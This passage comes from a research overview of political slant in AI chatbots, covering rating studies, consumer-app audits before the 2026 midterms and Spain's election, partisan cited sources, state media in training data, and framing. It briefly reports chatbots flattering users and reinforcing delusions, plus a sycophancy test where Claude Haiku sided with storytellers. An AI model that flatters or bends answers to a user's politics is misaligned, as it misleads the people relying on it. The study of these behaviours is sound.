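If Republicans rate a model at −0.30 and Democrats rate it at −0.10 (both numbers invented), and each party's ratings are off by the same amount in opposite directions, then the true slant s is −0.20 and the partisan shift b is 0.10. With equal numbers of each party, the shifts cancel out and the average is correct. But the same ratings would result if Democrats were accurate and Republicans exaggerated the slant, making s −0.10, or if Republicans were accurate and Democrats overlooked slant that matched their own views, making s −0.30. The ratings alone can't distinguish these cases. Questionnaires and phrase counts also show a left-wing lean, so raters are unlikely to be imagining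 it, but its size is much less certain, and a panel from another country might see a different lean.

Whether an answer is accurate is a separate question from whether readers find it slanted. In one experiment described below, the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing counts as a misconception because most academic economists reject it. A tenant organiser might read a correct summary of the economists' view as landlords' propaganda, while a landlord might find it neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this problem by choosing topics that depend mainly on values, but questions about tariffs and the minimum wage are also partly factual.

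Readers can see a text as fairer when they know a machine wrote it. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports an experiment on political news in which people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but thought the AI ones were less biased. Some readers may therefore overlook a slant in a chatbot's answer that they would notice in a newspaper column.

### Where people and LLM judges disagree

Hall reports that language models' grades of political answers often differ from Americans' ratings. Telling a model to be neutral changes what it writes, but Grimmer says the models still couldn't assess bias the way the respondents did. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that rewriting news with language models made partisans more receptive to coverage from the other side, but the models overestimated how well this worked.

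Other comparisons show moderate agreement between people and LLM judges. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people rated the political lean of 100 model responses on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the average ratings of three LLM judges, so the judges accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The three people came from the researchers' own lab, so they may not resemble the public.

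A model that judges political slant can't agree with people much more often than they agree with one another. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three people labelled political documents as left, centre or right, and any two of them agreed only 64% of the time. Five models agreed with the people between 35% and 63% of the time. Guessing would give about 33%. The best model therefore agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with one another. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found much the same for social bias in general.

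Such results can overstate how well an LLM judge performs. Researchers often compare the model with the pooled label of several people, but compare each person with only one other. The pooled label is easier to match because pooling removes individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrected for this on tasks such as summarising computer code, and people then outperformed the LLM judges overall on all three benchmarks. Pooling is even riskier in politics, because if Republicans call an essay slanted and Democrats call it fair, a judge that matches the average rating agrees with neither group.

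Surveys on this scale are too expensive to run regularly. Hall suggests that companies occasionally survey small groups and train models to predict their ratings, though he says models can't yet do this accurately.

### What people do when they believe a chatbot is biased

People base their beliefs about a model's politics partly on things other than its answers. In a nationally representative survey experiment, Calice, Bao and colleagues (*Polarized platforms?*, 2023) found that partisan cues affect what Americans believe about bias in news algorithms. Politicians now also accuse chatbots of bias.

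DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what such accusations do. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1). The model's instructions were to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

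- no information
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the person opposed
- a similar warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its politicians

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the partisan warning, and by 0.86 after the version about Altman. The last drop was 28% smaller than the drop without a warning (margin of error 16% to 40%). The general warning made almost no difference. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning.

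People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot's points without considering them. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to have another such conversation. The warning's effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

Believing that a model is biased makes people partly discount its arguments, regardless of how good they are, since ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group. Here the warnings helped people keep mistaken beliefs. The same resistance might protect users from a chatbot that really was slanted, but this experiment didn't test that. It also covered only a single short conversation, and warnings may work differently for users of writing assistants, because they aren't debating anyone.

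People don't necessarily avoid biased chatbots. In three experiments with 513 participants, Messer (2025) found that people accepted and relied on AI more when its slant seemed to match their own politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots, one drawing on left-wing outlets such as The Guardian and the other on right-wing outlets such as Fox News. Most liberals (89%) and most conservatives (64%) chose the chatbot that matched their politics. The study didn't offer a neutral chatbot, so this result is consistent with the finding that people prefer unslanted answers.

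In a second experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, then checked four with each of two chatbots and rated them again. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, each instructed to reflect one political side's principles. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. How far people thought the chatbot was from their own politics made little difference. The main exception was that when a true headline favoured the other side, confirmation from a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised trust less.

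This discount is much weaker than the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. One likely reason is that they explicitly warned people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party, whereas He and colleagues only showed people which outlets each chatbot used. People may also feel less attacked by a verdict on a headline than by an argument against their economic views.

The chatbots were right about most headlines, but people also followed their wrong verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it.

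## Audits of chatbots as people use them

Most of the tests described so far queried a model through its API. Ordinary users open an app or a website, where the company has added hidden instructions, a search tool and a memory of past conversations. Researchers rarely audit these products because doing so is slower and more expensive than querying the API, and companies' terms of service may forbid automated use.

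### What tests through the API miss

Consumer chatbots can also have filters that block certain replies, or a router that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. API tests usually bypass these too.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API. In each of 56 conversations, a language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into the website, and software sent messages from the same simulated user through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so API results can't be converted into website results with a fixed correction.

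The results also depended on the test date. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In October, the same endpoint (the same address and model name) showed roughly the reverse. These conversations weren't about party politics, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over, but the same additions are present when a voter asks a chatbot a question.

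A larger comparison shows that search and memory can't explain the whole difference between chatbot and API answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They turned memory off, and either turned search off or told the model not to use it. Answers were still 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API on average. The biggest gap was on a sycophancy test that describes a personal dispute twice, the second time with right and wrong reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the storyteller both times 28 percentage points more often in the chatbot than through the API.

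Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests. The average gap between chatbot and API scores, ignoring which was higher, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been out of date, and the companies may run slightly different models in the chatbot and the API. Either way, an outside researcher can't recreate the chatbot by copying its instructions.

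A company's products can also give different answers to political questions. When Proof News asked Claude through the API whether climate change is a hoax, Claude declined to answer and mentioned "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while Anthropic's consumer chatbot firmly rejected the idea. Molloy (2026) reports in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that Google's search chatbot wouldn't name the winner to people in the United States in October 2026. It named Joe Biden to people who connected from other countries, and Google's Gemini app also named him. Google called the problem a technical gap.

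### 160 ChatGPT accounts before the midterms

The most realistic audit so far comes from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, which tested ChatGPT inside people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The users reported their party, ideology and voting intention in a survey that ChatGPT never saw, then installed a browser extension that sent the chatbot questions chosen by political scientists. Some questions were about how tariffs had affected the country or where the Senate candidates stood on corruption. Others were requests for voting advice, for example on behalf of a Texan who cared most about the cost of living.

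The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory. They rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

The repeats are necessary because an answer with memory and one without would differ by chance even if memory did nothing. Two answers with memory off show how large the chance differences are, so the researchers could subtract that amount:

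memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

If the first gap averaged 0.7 points and the second 0.6 (both numbers are invented), memory would account for 0.1 points. A study without repeats might have attributed all 0.7 to memory. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

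This measure does not show which way answers moved, so it would be the same if memory pushed Democrats' answers to the right. The researchers therefore also measured how far memory moved answers towards the user's own party, which was 0.10 SD on average. Chance affects this second measure less, because random shifts to the left and right mostly cancel out.

A shift of 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, an answer with memory is closer to the user's party than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. No reader could notice that difference in a single answer. There could still be a few large changes behind the small average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. But answers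 also vary by chance, so a single pair can't show how memory affected what that person was told.

The judges found only 2 open endorsements among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that the answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

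The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. LLM judges are less of a concern here than in most studies, because a judge's own slant affects answers with memory on and off alike and cancels out. A bigger limitation is that the audit measures only what memory adds, and ChatGPT still has some information about the user with memory off. Experts also worded the questions, which removed the political clues in people's own phrasing. Those clues changed answers in the experiments with simulated users. The total effect of personalisation could therefore be larger than 0.10 SD.

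### Forcing a model to name a candidate

A test from the same month seems to directly contradict this. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race. It used the API with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. The counts below are derived from figures in a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?").

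| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers where it named a candidate from one of the two main parties, and Grok chose the Republican in 92% of such answers. Counting all answers, including refusals, GPT chose the Democrat in 75% and Grok chose the Republican in 66%.

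Convovo reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. This fits OpenAI's statement to The Free Press before the 2024 election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly ask. Developers have long objected to tests that bypass such instructions. Meta complained to The Free Press about a "leading, binary prompt" that forced its model to give an opinion. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when another election test used Llama 2, Meta replied that the model was for developers and that its public product mostly sent people to official information. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* makes a similar criticism of an earlier academic paper.

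The objection is right about what the app's users see, but the prompt alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT and Grok got the same prompt and chose candidates from opposite parties.

Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. Princeton measured how far freely written answers in the app lean, and how much memory changes that. Convovo measured which side a model picks when it has to choose. A forced choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that very slightly favors the Democrat in every race will name the Democrat every time, but it might write an almost balanced comparison if allowed to.

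The percentages also apply only to one set-up. In a follow-up, Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one made Grok refuse.

Convovo's result matters most for products that other companies build on these models. A start-up that makes a voting guide with the API doesn't automatically get the instructions that restrain ChatGPT. If the start-up tells the model to give a clear recommendation, its users could get answers like those in the table.

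### Recommendations before Spain's election

Researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights put 61 questions to six consumer assistants before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. They asked each assistant every question once in each of four languages (Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque), for a total of 1,464 queries. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the responses recommended a party directly, and another 7.7% ranked several parties by the user's priorities.

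Grok recommended a party in 40.6% of its responses and ChatGPT in 14.3%, down from over 43% in January. Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1%. Víctor Gil, one of the researchers, thinks companies are deliberately avoiding accusations of manipulation.

ChatGPT's 14% is still far above the rate of endorsements in the Princeton audit. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The Spanish questions included which party handles immigration best. Naming a party in reply counts as a recommendation, but it's a smaller step than telling someone how to vote.

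The Socialists received 23.6% of all recommendations, more than any other party, and the conservative People's Party received 15.7%. These totals mainly reflect Grok's answers. Each assistant got 244 queries, but Grok produced about 99 of the 149 responses that recommended a party. Grok named the Socialists and the People's Party about equally often, at around 20% each, while nearly half of ChatGPT's recommendations went to the Socialists.

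Ferran Lalueza, another of the researchers, says that the "clear progressive bias" of January has weakened and that the right-wing parties have gained ground. Part of that change could have occurred even if no assistant's political leaning changed, because many of the Socialists' mentions disappeared from the total when ChatGPT stopped making most of its recommendations. Combining the assistants into one figure hides this effect. Asking each question only once per language also obscures it, by leaving chance variation in every answer.

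Newspapers have also compared chatbots. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes a June 2026 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, which belongs to the social network Gab. It reports that the chatbots handled political questions very differently and that some had clearer slants than others. The scoring method matters a good deal in such comparisons. Checking whether an answer argues one side or both, as the Washington Post did, can reward false balance. It also counts an answer as balanced when it gives one side three strong arguments and the other a single weak one.

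### Slant from cited sources

A chatbot with no political lean can still give a slanted answer if its web search returns slanted pages. The risk is probably greatest in minor races, where few journalists report on the candidates and a campaign's allies can easily publish more than anyone else.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT cited such websites in answers about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives an example. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that looks like a local newspaper but whose 16 stories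 were all about McCann. The Beacon belongs to a network of sites, and ChatGPT cited at least one article from that network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

The source in this example does more than support a claim. McCann's plan may well have been the most detailed one the search found, because someone had built a website to publish it. A reader who checked the citation would find an article confirming the answer.

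NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news sites, found a similar rate across seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Journalists call these sites "pink slime", as in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026).

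NewsGuard sells labels showing users which news sources to trust, so it gains commercially if people believe chatbots choose their sources badly. Its decisions about which sites count as partisan therefore deserve scrutiny. NPR's similar result makes the finding more credible, since NPR doesn't sell such labels. But both tests concentrated on close races, which these sites target, so the rate is probably much lower for political questions in general.

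Citing a partisan site also doesn't prove that an answer is slanted, since a chatbot may cite the site only for the date of a debate. The two researchers who presented the audit in Politico Magazine make a stronger claim, that voters are "unknowingly being served partisan talking points" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). To establish that, they would have to compare the answers with the text of the sites, or with answers to the same questions when the sites are blocked.

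Developers have some control over this. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited. Business agreements may also matter. OpenAI pays to license articles from the German publisher Axel Springer. The Decoder describes a study in which two of the publisher's conservative outlets, Welt and Bild, made up about 13% of the references on ChatGPT's website but only 2% through the API. Welt was the most cited source on the website but ranked 61st through the API, so an audit that used only the API would have missed how often the website cited it.

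Chatbots from different companies also cite very different sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms, and collected 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind, and over half of its citations were to news. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6%, so a voter could easily learn who was ahead but not what either candidate wanted to do.

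## Where the slant comes from in training and design

Web pages fetched by a search tool can slant a model's answers, but models also give slanted answers without a search tool. Some of the slant must therefore come from how developers build and instruct the models.

### The text a model learns from

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news outlets or Reddit. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-wing text moved them right. RoBERTa's score on the social axis went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's politics, but it can't show why today's chatbots lean, because further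 training on one-sided text is very different from training on ordinary web text.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four pretraining collections and had language models classify the documents by political leaning. Across the collections, between 3.1% and 4.5% of documents were left-leaning and between 1.4% and 2.2% were right-leaning. Most of the rest had nothing to do with politics. The imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones in a check on news articles.

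Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the stances of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88, but any two sources that support more welfare and oppose stricter immigration rules will correlate highly, even if neither influenced the other. The four collections correlated at 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on almost as well. A stronger but expensive test would be to train the same model from scratch on ordinary text and on politically rebalanced text.

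It is also unclear which websites contribute most. Rozado points to Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers, whose authors lean left on average, but adds that these probably make up only a small part of the training text.

### State-controlled media

The evidence that training text affects a model's answers is better for state media, because researchers have traced the text from its source to those answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions.

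The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. Because the two sets of news covered similar events, subject matter alone can't explain the difference in their effects.

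Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, both shown in the same language, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. In a further test of 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Patriotic writing unrelated to state control could produce some of this pattern. Waight and colleagues replicated the language results on the newest models available at publication.

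The risk is greatest in languages with little text online. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a public training collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In English the share was only 0.19% in 2025, but the proportion of it from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The latest jump probably happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets mostly didn't.

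State media can also influence a model after training. When Li and colleagues supplied a country's state media articles alongside questions about territorial disputes, answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measured how often AI systems cited state-controlled outlets when they drew on a country's own media. Across 16 countries, the share was 16.7% for questions in the national language and 6.0% for those in English.

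### Before and after preference training

Comparing a model before and after the second stage of training is the obvious way to isolate that stage's effect. Rozado found that pretrained models were near the centre on questionnaires and leaned only slightly left on his other three measures, less than chat models did. But pretrained models often reply incoherently. If a model leans left by 0.4 points when it answers properly and half of its replies are random, its average lean will be only 0.2. Some of the apparent effect of preference training could therefore come from the model learning to answer questions.

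*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduced this problem by including example answers in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 and OLMo models, instruction training had small or moderate effects on most questions. It reversed the direction of the lean on several questions, so it didn't shift every answer to the left.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 unfinished sentences. The pretrained version wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned version described the policy and listed arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that the left lean in questionnaires may come from making a model choose when it would otherwise give both sides. That can't be the whole explanation, because chat models in Röttger and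 colleagues' writing test consistently favoured one side of some disputed issues without being forced to choose.

Tam also found that the tuned model still contained information about partisanship, although that information influenced the text much less. Preference training may therefore hide a political tendency without removing it, and a prompt that reveals the user's politics could bring it back.

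### Truthfulness and the reward model

Developers can't ask people to compare every answer, so many train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its scores guide the chatbot's training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics. All three scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

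Human preferences mix accuracy with tone, politeness and much else. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used four sets of everyday, encyclopaedic and scientific facts, removed the few political items, and started from three sizes of the pretrained model Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward models still scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

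The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the truth-trained models lean left because the left is more often right about the facts. According to the published estimates, the models leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much clearer. On taxes and the death penalty, they preferred the right-wing statements. Wording doesn't explain much either, since a simple model that counted short word sequences showed a similar lean on only one of the four sets of facts. The lean may come from associations that Pythia learned in pretraining, or from the political statements themselves, which GPT-3.5 wrote.

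Later work also weakens the case that the slant comes from the people who compare answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in reward models to the pretrained models they are built on. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with Pew survey respondents and found the best match with Southerners and people with less formal education. Groups with strong ideological views were among the worst matches. These results are compatible with a left lean because the comparison uses whole distributions of answers, so vague answers can match a divided group better than a united one, as with OpenAI's crude ada model.

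### Do larger models lean further left?

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave openly available models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting guide, for the 2025 election. They measured each model's agreement with five parties and gave each party imaginary seats in proportion. The model's score is the average position of those seats, from −1 for the Left party to +1 for the far-right AfD:

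score = (−1 × Left − 0.5 × SPD + 0 × Greens + 0.5 × CDU/CSU + 1 × AfD) / total

Suppose a model agrees with these parties on 70%, 65%, 68%, 45% and 35% of the statements, in that order (the numbers are invented). Its score is −45/283, or about 16% left of centre. The scale places the Greens at the exact centre because of where they sit in parliament, so agreement with them doesn't count as left-wing.

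Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, averaged 9% left of centre. Those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. But the 32-billion models came from different developers and had extra training in reasoning, so they differed in more than size. The Llama models are a fairer comparison because each generation came in a small and a large version, although Meta may have tuned the two differently.

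The Pythia models that Fulay and colleagues used all learned from the same pretraining text, and their political lean also usually grew with size. Differences in pretraining text therefore can't fully explain the trend. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend on the Political Compass Test in 14 languages.

Small models also tend to answer more erratically, which pulls their scores towards the centre. Extra size may simply let a model express a lean consistently. Researchers could check this by asking models about each statement and its opposite, then comparing only those that answer both consistently. Larger models aren't more biased on every measure. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) swapped the countries in otherwise identical conflict scenarios and found that the larger of two GPT-OSS models treated the countries more evenly.

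### Changes developers make on purpose

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of text, can give a model a chosen political leaning. Rozado tested two models tuned on partisan text, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, which leaned left and right as intended. A control is important in such tests because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning moved Political Compass scores, but the political content of the text made no distinct difference.

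A developer can also change a chatbot quickly by rewriting its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, acknowledged that a change to the response software had steered it towards a political topic.

Other changes to Grok can only be inferred from its answers. Readers rated its answers as left-leaning in late summer 2025, but in 2026 Grok took the conservative side on gender law in the Swedish writing test and mostly chose Republicans in Convovo's test. The methods differed, so these results don't measure a single trend. Both 2026 tests used the API, so the consumer app's system prompt is an unlikely cause of their results, but the results can't be used to separate the effects of new training text from those of new preference training.

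Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, notes that xAI presents Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Meta has said that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it aims to remove bias from its Llama models.

In China, official positions can enter a model through state regulation as well as through the training text. Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English could help separate the two. A slant that comes from Chinese text should be stronger in Chinese than in English, whereas a rule the developer imposes to comply with regulation should have a similar effect in both.

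Left-right questionnaires are poorly suited to finding either. Exler and colleagues placed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in the middle of the models they tested. Abboud and colleagues used conflict scenarios, which are more revealing, to test seven models from the United States, Europe and China, and scored unequal treatment from 0 to 15. Every model treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less equally than fictional or uncontested pairs. The gap was largest for China's Qwen3.5-122B (2.11 points) and smallest for Google's Gemma (0.50). For some models, much of the inequality came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The models differ in too many ways to attribute Qwen's larger gap to Chinese regulation.

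### Is a left lean unavoidable?

Hagendorff argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Rules against hate speech and discrimination reflect concerns about harm and fairness, which are central to progressive politics. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. An honest model also follows expert consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right more often reject. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against safety training.

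The argument about honesty has some force where a party's position contradicts good evidence, but evidence doesn't always favour the left, as economists' view of rent control shows. The argument about harmlessness is weaker, because people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do over abortion. If conservative values are missing from the guidelines, developers could add them, so the lean results from their choices rather than from harmlessness itself.

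Rozado thinks the lean can be corrected. He suggests that raters may follow prevailing cultural norms or guess what their employers want, and he recommends that models stay factual and avoid taking sides on questions of value where the competing views are lawful. His partisan models don't show that raters caused the original lean, or that a model's politics can change without making it less accurate.

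A better experiment would start with one pretrained model and train separate copies on the judgments of left-wing and right-wing raters. Both groups would see the same answers and follow the same instructions to reward accuracy and avoid harm. Researchers would then push each copy towards the political centre and measure what changed.

| Test | If honesty and harmlessness cause the lean | If the choice of raters causes it |
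|---|---|---|
| Change the raters' politics | Both copies lean left by similar amounts | Each copy leans towards its raters |
| Push the copies to the centre | Errors or harmful answers increase | Errors and harmful answers barely change |

If both copies of the model leaned left but could move to the centre without any loss, pretraining would be the more likely cause. Factual questions and value questions would need separate scores, since Hagendorff could be right about climate science but wrong about taxes.

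In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the second test. They turned Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them to reward answers. They then increased the reward for conservative arguments, reduced the reward for liberal ones by the same amount and left the other rewards unchanged. All three models they trained moved right, including on topics left out of the training, with little effect on how harmful their answers were. This is good evidence that harmlessness doesn't require a left lean, at least in models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. To test the claim about honesty, researchers would need to make the same comparison for accuracy on politically disputed facts.

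## How slant changes what a reader understands

A political lean that a model acquires in training affects readers only through the text of its answers. Readers draw conclusions from the order and wording of facts as well as from the facts themselves.

### Two summaries of the same facts

Suppose a city caps rent increases in 2023. Evictions then fall from 900 a year to 600, and permits for new flats fall from 1,000 a year to 700. The council will vote in May on whether to keep the cap. A summary that favours tenants could read:

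> Permits for new flats have fallen from 1,000 a year to 700 since the city introduced tenant protections in 2023. But landlords evicted 600 households last year, down from 900. In May, the council will decide whether to keep protecting tenants.

A summary that favours landlords could use the same facts:

> Evictions have fallen from 900 a year to 600 since the city introduced rent controls in 2023. But the council approved only 700 new flats last year, down from 1,000. In May, it will decide whether to keep holding back construction.

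Much of the difference between the summaries comes from the order of their points. Each concedes one point, then counters it with another after "but", and readers generally give more weight to the second. Swapping the two points reverses the apparent conclusion, even though the figures stay the same.

The summaries also use different names for the law. "Protections" implies that tenants face a danger, while "controls" implies interference. The summaries differ, too, in whose actions they mention. In the tenant summary, landlords evict households, but permits fall with no mention of who issues them. In the landlord summary, the council approves fewer flats, and evictions occur with no mention of who carries them out.

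The last sentence of each summary contains a presupposition, a claim it takes for granted instead of stating. "Whether to keep protecting tenants" presupposes that the cap has been protecting them. The presupposition remains even when the sentence is negated, since "the council will not keep protecting tenants" still implies that it has done so until now. Both presuppositions go beyond the evidence, because evictions and permits may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the cap. But a reader who checked only the figures would find no error in either summary.

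Caveats can be selective too. Higher interest rates might explain the fall in permits, and a stronger job market might explain the fall in evictions. A summary that mentions only interest rates makes the cap look better, although that caveat is reasonable.

Finally, a summary can leave out one of the two trends. Omission is the hardest of these devices to notice because, unlike a loaded word, a missing figure leaves nothing on the page for a careful reader to question. The LLM judge that Phan and colleagues used to detect covert bias checks for many of these devices.

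### Frames in AI summaries

The best-known account of framing as selection and emphasis comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. Entman wrote that a frame promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. The tenant summary promotes all four: the problem is eviction, landlords cause it, tenants deserve protection, and the council should keep the cap. In the landlord summary, the problem is a shortage of new flats, the council causes it, the controls are an intrusion, and the council should end them.

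*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often framing appears in news summaries by 27 models, using automated labels calibrated against 320 examples labelled by experts. The models' summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people, particularly on science and public health. The study did not measure which side the framing favoured.

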